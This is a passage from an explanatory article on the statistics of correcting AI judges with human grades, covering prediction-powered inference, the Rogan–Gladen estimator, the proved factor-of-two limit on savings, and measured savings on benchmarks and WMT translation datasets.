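Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, put all these estimators into one framework. They prove that plain PPI has a smaller asymptotic (large-sample) variance than Rogan–Gladen whenever the evaluator is imperfect but better than chance. They also prove that, for pass/fail grades, tuned PPI, the EIF estimator and maximum likelihood have the same asymptotic variance, and that no other regular estimator using only these data and assumptions can have a smaller one. A company with pass/fail grades therefore gains no precision in large samples from a more elaborate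 method than tuned PPI, unless it uses further information about the outputs. The minimum variance depends on the evaluator, as the next section shows with the factor-of-two theorem.

The equivalence holds because a pass/fail evaluator has only two possible grades, and a straight line can always pass through two points. With a rating scale, the expected true grade may not rise in a straight line. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that gave ratings of 1, 2 or 3 to outputs with a continuous true quality. When the average quality at a rating of 3 was much higher than the first two ratings would suggest, tuned PPI still gave valid intervals, but estimating the average quality separately at each rating gave narrower ones. A company whose evaluator scores from 1 to 10 should check whether going from 9 to 10 reflects the same increase in true quality as going from 4 to 5.

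### What the comparison found

For pass/fail grades, Chen and colleagues simulated samples of 2,000 outputs, of which 1%, 5% or 10% had human labels. They varied the pass rate from 10% to 90% and the AI grader's sensitivity and specificity from 0.6 to 0.8, and ran each combination 1,000 times. When p and q were equal, tuned PPI and the EIF estimator usually gave confidence intervals 35 to 55% narrower than plain PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from tuned PPI. The corrected estimators' 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time, or more often for Rogan–Gladen, while intervals from uncorrected AI grades often missed it.

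The researchers then used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. They estimated how often voters preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges. The researchers treated a random 10% of the votes as known and hid the rest, repeating the split 1,000 times.

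Tuned PPI, EIF and maximum likelihood gave 90% intervals that averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide and contained the true value close to 90% of the time. Plain PPI's intervals averaged 35 to 44 points. Rogan–Gladen's averaged 76 to 96 points, which gives almost no information about a value that must be between 0 and 100%. In three of the six combinations of judge and rival, the interval from uncorrected AI grades never contained the true value.

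These results show which correction is best, but not that the judges saved any human votes, because Chen and colleagues don't report an interval from the known votes alone. With about 45 votes and a win rate near 50%, the standard formula gives a 90% interval about 25 points wide, slightly narrower than any they report. The judges were weak on this task, with sensitivities and specificities that imply a ρ² of only 0.02 to 0.22, so even the best estimator could narrow the interval only a little. With so few votes, the extra uncertainty from estimating the correction could easily outweigh that gain.

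Rogan–Gladen can work well with a strong evaluator. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to 65,704 pairs of points from different reviewers of the same paper, to estimate how often the two points are similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.97, and ρ² works out to about 0.72. With an evaluator that good, Rogan–Gladen also beats ground truth alone, at least where similar pairs are about as common as they were among the 164.

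The Rogan–Gladen formula can also give impossible answers. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents that handle transactions, where the AI judge flagged no defects and human review confirmed 23. When the judge flags nothing, the formula's estimate of the defect rate is zero or negative, whatever the judge's sensitivity. The tuned PPI formula avoids this problem because, if the evaluator gives every output the same grade, A and A′ are equal and the estimate is the experts' average.

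### When does a corrected judge beat human grading?

A poster at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) seems to show that AI evaluators aren't yet good enough to save any human grading. It compares using a fixed number of human grades to correct an AI judge with using them to estimate the pass rate directly. A shaded region marks the combinations of sensitivity and specificity at which the corrected judge gives the lower variance, and according to the poster, "No evaluated judge sits inside the favorable (dark) region yet".

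The poster presents *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Chungpa Lee and four co-authors. Its corrected judge uses the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The researchers tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B, an early chatbot, and other models. The stronger judges, such as Claude Opus 4.6, were closer to the region but still outside it.

The favourable region turns out to have a simple description in terms of ρ². With unlimited AI grades, a weight helps only if it is below twice the regression slope, so Rogan–Gladen needs 1/(p + q − 1) to be below that. The slope multiplied by p + q − 1 is ρ², so the condition is just

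ρ² > ½.

A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity cannot meet this condition at any pass rate if both are below 85%. If both are 90%, it meets the condition for pass rates between about 17% and 83%. The evaluator in the running example does not meet it at any pass rate, because its ρ² always stays below 0.39.

Tuned PPI, by contrast, can reduce human grading whenever ρ² is above zero. A judge with a ρ² of 0.4 is outside the poster's region, but it could still save 40% of the human grading, given enough AI grades and a large enough double-graded sample. So the poster's result means that none of the seven judges could halve the human grading on this task, though they may still be able to reduce it.

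The result also depends on the task. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that GPT-4.1-mini does fall inside the region on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons between chatbot answers. The paper justifies accepting Rogan–Gladen's higher variance because the correction remains valid when the double-graded outputs have a different pass rate from the rest, as long as p and q are the same in both groups.

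### What has to be true

PPI requires the double-graded outputs to be a random sample of the outputs the company wants to know about. Suppose the 200 double-graded outputs came from an older version of the system with a pass rate of 60%. The evaluator's bias on that version is +6 points instead of −2, so plain PPI subtracts 6 from the new version's 78% and gives 72%, eight points below the true 80%. Tuned PPI, with λ = 0.51, gives 66% because it relies more on the old sample. The mistake would not show up in either standard error. Rogan–Gladen would still centre on 80% if sensitivity and specificity hadn't changed, but the later section on changing evaluators explains why that assumption is often doubtful.

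The lay summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* on ICML's website describes the calibration-based approach, which includes PPI, as "often, though not always" more reliable for the same number of human labels. The proof has no exceptions for large random samples, so any exceptions must come from small or non-random samples.

The company also mustn't have tuned the evaluator on the double-graded outputs. If it keeps rewriting the evaluator's prompt until the grades match the experts' on those 200, the evaluator's error will be smaller on them than on new outputs. The correction and the reported standard error will then both be too small, since both come from the same 200. The company should use one set of expert-graded outputs to improve the evaluator and a fresh set to calculate the correction. Choosing the best of several evaluators on the same outputs causes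 a milder version of the same problem.

Finally, the target has to be an average or something calculated from averages, such as the difference between two systems' pass rates. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to regression coefficients, which a company could use to estimate how the pass rate changes with question length.

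## The factor-of-two limit: what is proved and under what assumptions

Tuned PPI can reduce the number of ground-truth grades needed for a given precision by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²). Dorner and colleagues prove that for pass/fail grades no unbiased estimator can do better, and that ρ² can't exceed one half when the evaluator is no more accurate than the system it grades. Such an evaluator can therefore replace at most half of the ground-truth grades, however many AI grades the company buys.

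### No unbiased estimator beats tuned PPI

Their Theorem 5 covers a company with n double-graded outputs and N outputs that have only an AI grade, all drawn at random from the same population. The estimator may combine the grades in any way, but it has to be unbiased whatever the values of b, p and q. It also sees only the grades, so it can't use the text of a question to guess whether the evaluator is right about it. Under these conditions its variance is never lower than that of tuned PPI with the best weight:

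Var ≥ [ Var(s)/n ] × [ 1 − ρ²N/(N + n) ].

The proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard limit on the precision of unbiased estimators. The bound depends on how much the probability of the observed data changes when the unknown quantities change slightly. The data contain a lot of information about b if a small change in b would make the observed grades much less likely. But if changes in p and q can offset that change, so that the grades remain about as likely, the data contain little information about b and no unbiased estimator of b can be precise.

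For outputs with only an AI grade, this offsetting is complete, because they reveal only μ, the share that the evaluator passes, however many of them the company has. Suppose the company knows that μ is exactly 78% and that p is 0.9. The pass rate could be 70% with a specificity of 0.5, 80% with a specificity of 0.7, or 85% with a specificity of 0.9. The company can distinguish these cases only with double-graded outputs.

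Dorner and colleagues write the information in each of the two samples as a three-by-three matrix, with a row and a column for each of b, p and q. They add the matrices and invert the sum. The entry for b in the inverse is the lowest variance that an unbiased estimator of b can have. Using software for the algebra, they show that this entry equals the variance of tuned PPI.

There is also a way to see the limit without matrices. The evaluator sorts the outputs into two groups, passes and fails. Unlimited AI grades tell the company exactly how large the groups are, which is 78% and 22% in the running example. But only the experts can tell it what share of each group is good. These shares are 92.3% and 36.4%, so the average variance within the groups is

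0.78 × 0.923 × 0.077 + 0.22 × 0.364 × 0.636 = 0.106.

Without the evaluator, the variance of a single ground-truth grade is 0.16. Dividing 0.16 by 0.106 gives the same limit of 1.51 as before.

The Cramér–Rao argument applies to exactly unbiased estimators, but tuned PPI is slightly biased when the company estimates the weight from the same data. This makes no difference in large samples, because Chen and colleagues find the same minimum variance for a much wider class of estimators. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) likewise describes 1 − ρ² as the limit for all asymptotically unbiased estimators when the grades are pass/fail.

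The theorem that Dorner and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2025 didn't explicitly require random samples. A later version adds this condition, restricts the claim to non-adaptive evaluation and corrects a misprint in the proof, but leaves the bound unchanged.

### Why ρ² stops at one half

The second result needs an assumption about the evaluator. The frontier condition is that agreement is at least one half and no higher than the system's pass rate:

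0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ b.

Dorner and colleagues use the frontier condition to describe the evaluation of a new leading system by an older model. On questions with two possible answers, agreement is the evaluator's accuracy, so the condition means that the evaluator is no more accurate than the system. An evaluator that passed every output unread would agree with the ground truth on a share b of outputs, so an evaluator that meets the condition agrees with the experts no more often than that.

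Theorem 6 states that ρ² is at most one half under this condition. Combined with Theorem 5, this implies that τ is at most 2 (Corollary 7).

This is because, when the pass rate and the agreement are fixed, an evaluator with higher specificity makes fewer wrong passes and so must make more wrong fails. In the table, both are 80%, so the evaluator always makes 200 mistakes per thousand outputs.

| Specificity (q) | Sensitivity (p) | Wrong passes | Wrong fails | Bias (points) | ρ² | Limit on τ |
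|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 150 | 50 | +10 | 0.06 | 1.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 50 | 150 | −10 | 0.24 | 1.32 |
| 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 | 200 | −20 | 0.38 | 1.60 |

The largest saving comes when the evaluator never passes a bad output (q = 1). Dorner and colleagues prove that the maximum of ρ² always lies either there or at q = 0, where the evaluator passes every bad output. They differentiate ρ² with respect to q and find that its only turning point in the valid range is a minimum, where ρ² is zero. At q = 0, ρ² never exceeds one ninth, while at q = 1 it rises towards one half as agreement and the pass rate both approach 100%.

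Splitting the outputs into passes and fails shows why q = 1 is the best case. In the last row of the table, the evaluator passes 600 of 1,000 outputs, all of them good. Of the 400 it fails, half are good and half are bad. The passes have zero variance, so the experts have nothing left to learn about them. The fails have a variance of 0.25 and make up 0.4 of the outputs, so the average variance within the groups is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. The variance without the evaluator is 0.16, which gives a ratio of 1.6.

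The same calculation works for any pass rate and gives a sharper limit than 2. An evaluator that errs as often as the system, and only by failing good outputs, wrongly fails a share 1 − b of all outputs. It also correctly fails the bad ones, which are another 1 − b. The fails therefore make up 2(1 − b) of the outputs, and half of them are good, so the average variance within the groups is 2(1 − b)/4. Dividing b(1 − b) by this gives

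τ = 2b.

This limit for a given pass rate follows from Dorner and colleagues' proof, which contains the equivalent formula ρ² = (2b − 1)/(2b), though they don't state the limit itself. No evaluator that meets the frontier condition can exceed it. At the edge q = 1, savings rise with agreement, and the condition caps agreement at b. The other edge, q = 0, is always worse.

So the ceiling is 1.2 for a system with a pass rate of 60%, 1.6 at 80% and 1.8 at 90%, and it approaches 2 only as the pass rate approaches 100%. At a pass rate of 99%, the best evaluator that the condition allows has a sensitivity of about 99% and a specificity of 100%. In every thousand outputs, it rejects all ten bad ones and about ten good ones, so a rejected output is about as likely to be good as bad. Even with unlimited AI grades, this evaluator can save only about half of the experts' work.

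To reach the ceiling, an evaluator must also make all its mistakes in one direction, which makes it heavily biased. In the table, the evaluator with the largest saving passes 60% of the outputs of a system whose true pass rate is 80%. The unbiased evaluator in the table has a limit of 1.16, and no unbiased evaluator that meets the frontier condition has a limit above 1.33. A company that adjusts its evaluator until the average AI grade matches the experts' average may therefore reduce its savings. PPI removes the bias anyway, so it's better to choose the settings that give the highest ρ².

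### Systems that are right wherever the evaluator is right

The limit is much lower for the strictly better systems discussed earlier, which were ranked in reverse order. Dorner and colleagues prove in Proposition 11 that τ is at most 1.125 in this case, again with two possible answers and the evaluator's own answers as the key.

Suppose the evaluator answers 80% of the questions correctly and the system 90%. Suppose also that whenever the system is wrong, the evaluator has the same wrong answer and passes it, so q is zero. Out of 1,000 answers, the evaluator passes 800 good ones and 100 bad ones, and fails 100 good ones.

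A fail from this evaluator therefore proves that the answer is good. Tuned PPI can use this by giving the evaluator's grades a negative weight, but ρ² is only 0.012, so the evaluator saves about 1% of the ground-truth grades.

In this case, the maximum saving is smaller when the evaluator is more accurate. If the evaluator's accuracy is x, the largest possible ρ² over all strictly better systems is (1 − x)²/(1 + x)², which falls as x rises. The maximum of 1.125 requires an evaluator that is right only half the time and a system that is right three quarters of the time. Real systems are rarely strictly better than their evaluators, but shared mistakes bring them closer to this case.

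### Evaluators that are more accurate than the system

The frontier condition doesn't hold for an evaluator that makes fewer mistakes than the system. For this case, Dorner and colleagues prove a more general limit in an appendix. Let the error ratio, ε, be the evaluator's error rate divided by the system's. If ε is at most 1, and the pass rate and agreement are both at least one half, then

τ ≤ 2/ε.

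An evaluator that errs half as often as the system could therefore reduce the number of ground-truth grades needed by up to a factor of four. For a tenfold reduction, ε has to be 0.2 or less. If the system's error rate is 10%, for example, the evaluator can be wrong on at most 2% of the outputs.

Such an evaluator still wouldn't deliver a tenfold saving. With a pass rate of 90% and 20 mistakes per thousand outputs, the formula for ρ² gives a limit on τ between 4.6 and 5.4, depending on how the mistakes divide into wrong passes and wrong fails. The highest value again belongs to an evaluator that makes only wrong fails. Repeating the calculation behind the 2b limit, but with ε(1 − b) wrong fails instead of 1 − b, gives a best case of

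τ = b(1 + 1/ε).

This formula equals 2b when ε is 1, but only about half of 2/ε when ε is small and the pass rate is high. By this formula, a tenfold saving on a system that is right 90% of the time requires an evaluator that misjudges fewer than 1% of the system's outputs.

Few kinds of ground truth are consistent enough for an evaluator to show such a low error rate. When experts often disagree, as they did in GDPval, even a perfect evaluator would appear to make many mistakes when judged against a single expert's verdicts.

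The evaluator in the running example also violates the frontier condition, because it agrees with the experts on 86% of the outputs and the system's pass rate is only 80%. Its error ratio is 0.14/0.20, or 0.7, so the general limit is 2/0.7, or about 2.9. An evaluator with the same number of mistakes, all of them wrong fails, would reach 1.94. This evaluator's actual limit is 1.51, because 60 of its 140 mistakes per thousand outputs are wrong passes.

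Being slightly more accurate than the system is therefore not enough for an evaluator to exceed a factor of two. At a pass rate of 80%, even an evaluator whose only errors are wrong fails must agree with the ground truth about 87% of the time. An evaluator whose wrong passes and wrong fails cancel must agree about 91% of the time. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, which the next section describes, most evaluators that were stronger than the system stayed below a factor of two.

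### Scores instead of pass/fail verdicts

Theorem 10 extends the factor-of-two limit to evaluators that give the probability that an output is good, rather than a pass or a fail. Such scores should help, because they distinguish a confident pass from an uncertain one.

The theorem uses scores recalibrated in the same way as in the EIF estimator, so if 70% of the outputs that the evaluator scores at 0.9 are good, their recalibrated score is 0.7. Soft agreement is the average probability that the recalibrated scores assign to the ground-truth grade. An output with a recalibrated score of 0.7 contributes 0.7 if it is good and 0.3 if it is bad. Dorner and colleagues prove that if soft agreement is no higher than b, then ρ² is at most one half, so PPI can't reduce the number of ground-truth grades needed by more than a factor of two.

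For graded scores, Dorner and colleagues prove the limit only for PPI, because their Cramér–Rao argument requires that there be just three unknown numbers, and a score can have any distribution. Other estimators can beat PPI on such scores. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, the lowest possible variance in large samples comes from using the expected ground-truth grade at each score. This expected grade is the recalibrated score, which Dorner and colleagues' proof covers. Together, the two results extend the limit to every asymptotically unbiased estimator that uses only the scores and the ground-truth grades.

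Theorem 10 is less informative than Theorem 6, though, because its condition is so close to its conclusion. Writing SO for soft agreement, the proof shows that a recalibrated score has

ρ² = 1 − (1 − SO) / ( 2b(1 − b) ).

Substituting SO = b gives ρ² = 1 − 1/(2b), which is again the 2b limit. So requiring soft agreement to be at most b is the same as requiring the recalibrated score to save no more than the 2b limit allows. To check this condition, a company has to estimate the quantity that determines its savings.

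Unlike Theorem 6, Theorem 10 covers the running example. After recalibration, the evaluator's soft agreement is 78.7%, just below the 80% pass rate, even though its ordinary agreement is 86%.

### What changes without each assumption

Requiring an estimator to be unbiased rules out those that are accurate only if the company has guessed something correctly. An extreme example is an estimator that always answers "80%", which has no variance and is exactly right for a system with that pass rate. A more useful example is the plain average of the AI grades. If the company somehow knew that the evaluator's bias was at most one point, the average of 2,000 AI grades would have a typical error of at most 1.4 points. Matching that with ground-truth grades alone would take about 860 of them.

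But the company would need evidence for that belief. Measuring the bias of the evaluator in the running example with a standard error of one point would take about 1,400 outputs graded by both the evaluator and the experts. The experts' grades on those outputs alone would give the pass rate with a standard error of 1.1 points.

The factor-of-two limit depends on random sampling. The best evaluator at a pass rate of 80%, described earlier, passes only good outputs, and half of the outputs it fails are also good. If the company had the experts grade only the fails, the same number of ground-truth grades would give a τ of 4 instead of 1.6. But the company would have to know that the passes were all good, and it can only learn this by having experts grade some of them. Dorner and colleagues mention sampling strategies as one way around their result, and the section on dividing the budget explains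 how well they work. Even when the outputs are chosen carefully, the savings still depend on the evaluator's quality. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which combines several AI predictors with selective labelling, concludes that the predictive quality of the available models limits the achievable precision.

The theorem also assumes that the estimator uses only the outputs' grades. A company might also be able to use each question's topic and length to predict which AI grades are wrong. Adjusting the grades with these predictions gives better scores, which increase the savings if they raise ρ². Justified assumptions about the evaluator can also help. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) shows that they lower the minimum variance, and its example is the assumption that true quality never falls as the judge's score rises. For pass/fail grades, this only means that outputs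 the evaluator passes are good more often than those it fails, which a reasonably large double-graded sample would show anyway.

If the company already knew p and q, the factor-of-two limit would not apply. The Rogan–Gladen formula would give an estimate of b from the AI grades alone, and more AI grades would always make the estimate more precise. In the running example, 2,000 AI grades and no new ground-truth grades would give a standard error of 1.5 points, the same as about 670 ground-truth grades would give.

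But p and q can change from one system to the next, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that a correction may not work equally well for different models. If specificity had fallen from 0.7 to 0.6 without the company noticing, its estimate would centre on 83.3% instead of 80%, and buying more AI grades wouldn't correct the error. Dorner and colleagues therefore treat the error rates as unknown for every new system.

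Two papers make assumptions that fall between knowing p and q exactly and knowing nothing about them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* uses information about the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates in its estimate. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) assumes that a limited number of parameters describe the models' scores and the judge's sensitivity to them. Human comparisons determine the leading term of its minimum variance, but under its conditions adding AI comparisons continues to improve precision. Each approach saves more than Theorem 5 allows only to the extent that its additional assumptions are true.

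The frontier condition compares the evaluator's accuracy at grading with the system's accuracy at its task, which makes sense only if the two tasks are about equally hard. Grading can be much easier, as when someone checks a proof they could never have found. An evaluator may then have a far lower error rate than the system, even if the evaluator is the weaker model, and savings of more than a factor of two become possible. Dorner and colleagues add that such savings are also possible when there is enough data to train a specialised evaluator.

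Developers can also try to make grading easier, for example by having two models debate an answer in front of the judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that, on code and logic tasks, debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge.

Even for exam questions, an evaluator's accuracy in answering can differ from how often its grades agree with the ground truth. Suppose a multiple-choice exam has four options per question, the system answers 82% of the questions correctly, and the evaluator, which grades using its own answers as the key, answers 80% correctly. Both are wrong on 10% of the questions, and in 40% of those cases they choose different wrong answers, so the evaluator correctly fails the system's answer even though its own is also wrong. This raises its agreement with the ground truth to 84%. Because that is above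 the system's pass rate, Theorem 6 doesn't apply, even though the evaluator answers fewer questions correctly than the system. This makes little difference here, since the limit on τ is only 1.34. But the popular summary of the theorem, that an evaluator no more accurate than the system can't save more than half of the ground-truth grading, is strictly true only if "accurate" refers to the evaluator's grading.

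The limit also takes the ground truth as given. If a second expert would have graded many outputs differently, the savings shrink. With the annotator noise that Chaganty and colleagues measured for question answering, an evaluator with a ρ² of one half would reach a τ of 1.34 instead of 2. If the experts make systematic errors, every correct AI grade that contradicts theirs counts as an error under the theorem.

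The proofs don't require the cheap grader to be a model, and Dorner and colleagues note that their results apply equally to crowdworkers. Suppose specialists would pass 90% of a system's medical answers, and nurses would agree with the specialists on 90% of the answers. The nurses' grades could then replace at most 44% of the specialists' grades, the same limit as for an AI evaluator with that agreement rate.

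The theorems apply to a single system's pass rate. To estimate the gap between two systems, a company can choose both tuning weights together, and this may give a more precise estimate than tuning each system's estimate separately and subtracting. Dorner and colleagues derive the best weights for this but warn that a system's estimated score then depends on which system it is compared with, so the results may not form a consistent ranking.

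If only the order matters, AI grades may be enough without any correction. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) finds that rankings from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with rankings by ground-truth accuracy. This is compatible with the factor-of-two theorem, because a correct order doesn't require accurate pass rates. Remeli and Hardt could only test the agreement where ground truth was available, so a company that relies on it for a new kind of task is assuming that it carries over.

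## What savings have been measured

Dorner and colleagues measured how much real evaluators could save on the benchmarks MMLU, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench. For each benchmark, they took outputs that already had ground-truth grades, calculated ρ² between those grades and the evaluator's, and converted it to the limit on τ, 1/(1 − ρ²). The results are best cases because this limit assumes unlimited AI grades and the ideal tuning weight.

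### Exam questions

The MMLU experiment used models' answers from the HELM leaderboard, focused on the top ten models of July 2024, and pooled all 57 subjects into one test. Each judge graded answers by checking whether they matched its own.

With these pass/fail grades, τ stayed below 2, and often well below, except when the best models of the time graded Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. τ was below 2 even when the grader was somewhat more accurate than the model it graded, as when GPT-4 graded Llama-3-70B.

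A rough calculation shows how this can happen. GPT-4 answers 84% of the questions correctly and Llama-3-70B 79%. Suppose both are wrong on 12% of the questions and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those, the rate Kim and colleagues found on HELM. In every thousand Llama-3-70B answers, GPT-4 then passes 72 wrong ones and fails 40 correct ones. That gives a ρ² of 0.42 and a τ of 1.7.

If GPT-4 made the same number of each kind of mistake on a system that is right only half the time, ρ² would rise to 0.60 and τ to 2.5. The weaker system's grades vary more from question to question, so the error from 112 mistakes per thousand is smaller relative to that variation. An evaluator therefore saves more grading on weaker systems, which developers of leading models have less reason to evaluate.

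TruthfulQA asks questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Dorner and colleagues had the top three models on HELM's TruthfulQA leaderboard grade one another and several weaker models. τ stayed below 2 even when the strongest model, Palmyra-X, graded the weakest, Llama-2-7B. One possible reason is that models learn the same misconceptions from their training data, but the experiment didn't test this.

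Another experiment replaced pass/fail grades with probabilities. The judge, Llama-3.1-405B, gave a probability to each of the four options on an MMLU question. These were rescaled to add up to 1, and the evaluated model's score was the probability of the answer it had chosen. An answer that the judge considered 55% likely therefore scored 0.55 instead of a full pass.

Using the judge's probabilities instead of its pass/fail grades increased τ for every model graded. τ remained below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly weaker. For Llama-3-70B, whose accuracy was about five points lower than the judge's, τ rose from below 2 to slightly above it. A company that can get probabilities from its evaluator should therefore use them, though they didn't change the overall conclusion.

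All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them several times. The MMLU experiment also tests only one way of grading. A judge that reads both the answer and the reasoning behind it might detect mistakes it would have made when answering alone.

### Human preferences

On MT-Bench, the ground truth is which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Dorner and colleagues used the published verdicts on six chatbots. For each question and pair of chatbots, they compared the human experts' majority vote with GPT-4's verdict, leaving out ties and using only the first of the two turns in each conversation. A chatbot's score was the share of its comparisons it won. τ came close to 2 for some chatbots but did not reach it for any.

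The factor-of-two theorem doesn't explain this result. It requires that the judge agree with the experts no more often than the chatbot wins, and few chatbots win 85% of their comparisons. The explanation is simply that GPT-4 wasn't accurate enough. If a chatbot wins half its comparisons and the judge is equally accurate on its wins and its losses, then with agreement of a,

ρ² = (2a − 1)².

Agreement of 70% gives a ρ² of 0.16, 80% gives 0.36 and 90% gives 0.64. The judge needs just over 85% agreement to save half the human votes. Zheng and colleagues measured 85% agreement between GPT-4 and individual voters, which corresponds to a τ of 1.96.

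Disagreement among the voters also limits the savings. In the same study, two people agreed 81% of the time when neither called a tie. For an evenly matched chatbot, their votes therefore have a correlation of 2 × 0.81 − 1, or 0.62. An evaluator can't predict the part of a vote that depends on who casts it, so 0.62 is also the highest ρ² it could reach against single votes. Even an evaluator that predicted exactly what share of people would prefer each answer would have a τ of only 2.6. Using the majority of several votes as ground truth raises this limit, but each ground-truth grade then requires several votes.

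Newer judges don't necessarily save more. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 compare Claude Opus 4 with three rivals, and the limit on τ was between 1.02 and 1.28, far below GPT-4's best results on MT-Bench. But many of the MT-Bench comparisons were easy because some of the chatbots were much weaker than the others. Claude Opus 4 and its rivals were closer in quality, and the ground truth came from ordinary users' votes.

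### Comparing two systems

A company usually wants to know whether a new system is better than the old one, and by how much. It can have experts grade both systems' answers to the same questions (a paired design) or to different questions (an unpaired design). In a paired design, the company subtracts one system's grade from the other's on each question and averages the differences. It can do the same with the AI grades and apply tuned PPI to the differences. The earlier formulas still hold, except that ρ² is now the squared correlation between the difference in the systems' ground-truth grades on a question and the difference in their AI grades.

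This ρ² can be quite different from the ρ² for a single system. Suppose the old system is the one in the running example, with a pass rate of 80%, and the new system has a pass rate of 84%. Out of every 1,000 questions, both systems answer 720 well, only the old one answers 80 well, only the new one answers 120 well, and neither answers the remaining 80 well. The evaluator has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on both systems, and its mistakes on the two answers to a question are independent.

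The value of ρ² is 0.34 and 0.31 for the two systems' individual pass rates, but only 0.24 for the difference between them. Both systems tend to succeed on the easy questions and fail on the hard ones, and subtraction removes this shared part of the ground-truth grades. The evaluator's independent mistakes don't cancel, so the difference between its grades contains the noise from both sets of grades.

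The following table gives the standard error of the estimated gap, in percentage points, when experts grade 200 answers from each system.

| | Experts only | With unlimited AI grades |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each system | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Same questions for both systems | 3.1 | 2.7 |

Using the same questions for both systems improves precision about as much as unlimited AI grades do, and it costs nothing. Combining the two improves precision further, though by less than the sum of their separate gains. To bring two standard errors down to the four-point gap between these systems, the company needs expert grades on about 740 questions per system if each system gets different questions, 500 if both get the same questions, and 380 if both get the same questions and the company also has unlimited AI grades.

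The evaluator's mistakes on the two systems' answers may not be independent. If it misinterprets a question and wrongly fails both answers, the mistakes cancel and ρ² for the difference rises. If it scores one system's style higher, the resulting errors don't cancel. PPI keeps this bias from distorting the ranking, but the added noise still reduces the savings.

### Six translation datasets

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) measured these savings for machine translation, where researchers have long compared systems using both human ratings and automatic metrics. It used six datasets from the 2022 to 2024 editions of WMT, an annual translation competition. Each has 1,098 to 1,955 source texts, translations from 11 to 17 systems, a human score for every translation, and scores from 25 to 35 automatic metrics.

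To calculate the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio, researchers take the squared correlation between the human score differences and the metric's score differences for each pair of systems, then average over all pairs. A ratio of 0.4 means that researchers using the metric would need about 40% fewer human-scored texts for the same precision, provided they have many more texts scored only by the metric.

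The table shows the ratio as a percentage for the best metric, the median metric and BLEU, an older word-overlap metric. The last column shows the share of human scores saved by having all systems translate the same texts. It is calculated from the average increase in variance that Gao and colleagues report for unpaired designs without a metric.

| Languages | Best metric | Median metric | BLEU | Saved by pairing |
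|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 15.5% | 5.1% | 1.3% | 56% |
| English–Russian | 13.5% | 5.0% | 1.4% | 64% |
| Chinese–English | 9.3% | 3.7% | 0.5% | 56% |
| English–Chinese | 18.6% | 8.8% | 0.3% | 14% |
| Japanese–English | 10.1% | 5.7% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 12.4% | 7.2% | 4.3% | 36% |

The best metrics were versions of MetricX and COMET, neural networks trained on human ratings of translations. They were equivalent to a τ of only 1.10 to 1.23. In five of the six datasets, pairing saved more than the best metric did. When a metric was used as well, the paired design still gave the lower variance for at least 92% of the combinations of metric and system pair in every dataset.

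GEMBA, a language-model judge that asks GPT-4 to find the errors in a translation, would save 9.0% of the grading on English–Chinese and 6.2% on Japanese–English. A related version would save 6.9% on Czech–Ukrainian. All three results are near the middle of the table for their dataset.

These savings are low partly because they are for estimating the difference between two systems' scores. For Chinese–English, the best metric, COMET-22, has an average correlation of 0.56 with the human scores within a single system's translations. Squaring this suggests a saving of about 32% when estimating one system's average score, compared with 9.3% when comparing two systems. In every dataset except English–Chinese, the best metric's ratio was lower than its squared single-system correlation. A metric that recognises hard texts helps estimate one system's average, but comparing two systems on the same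 texts already removes most of the variation due to difficulty.

As in the 2018 work on BLEU and ROUGE, a metric can rank systems well and still save very little human scoring. Across the 17 Japanese–English systems, average BLEU scores correlated at 0.94 with average human scores, but BLEU would save only 1.6% of the human scoring. The best metric also depends on the purpose. On English–German, COMET-20 ranked first by soft pairwise accuracy, a measure of agreement with human comparisons that WMT has adopted for ranking metrics, but only tenth by the saving ratio, at 9.1%.

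Gao and colleagues checked whether the ratio predicts actual savings. They repeatedly sampled each dataset to find how many human-scored texts were needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two systems, with and without each metric. The total number of texts saved correlated with the ratio at 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the dataset. The correlation isn't perfect because some systems differ so much that a few human scores are enough to tell them apart, so there is nothing for a metric to save.

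A separate test used 20 to 200 human-scored texts and another 800 with only metric scores. The 95% confidence intervals from GEMBA's scores alone were very narrow, but only about 30% of them contained the true difference. With PPI, close to 95% did, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

With so few additional texts, the savings are smaller than the ratio suggests. If 200 texts have human scores and 800 don't, a saving of 15.5% falls to 12.4% under the formula for tuned PPI. The researchers also treat the human scores as exact, so the ratios don't show how much of the shortfall comes from inconsistent raters rather than poor metrics.

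### Using the evaluator only where it helps

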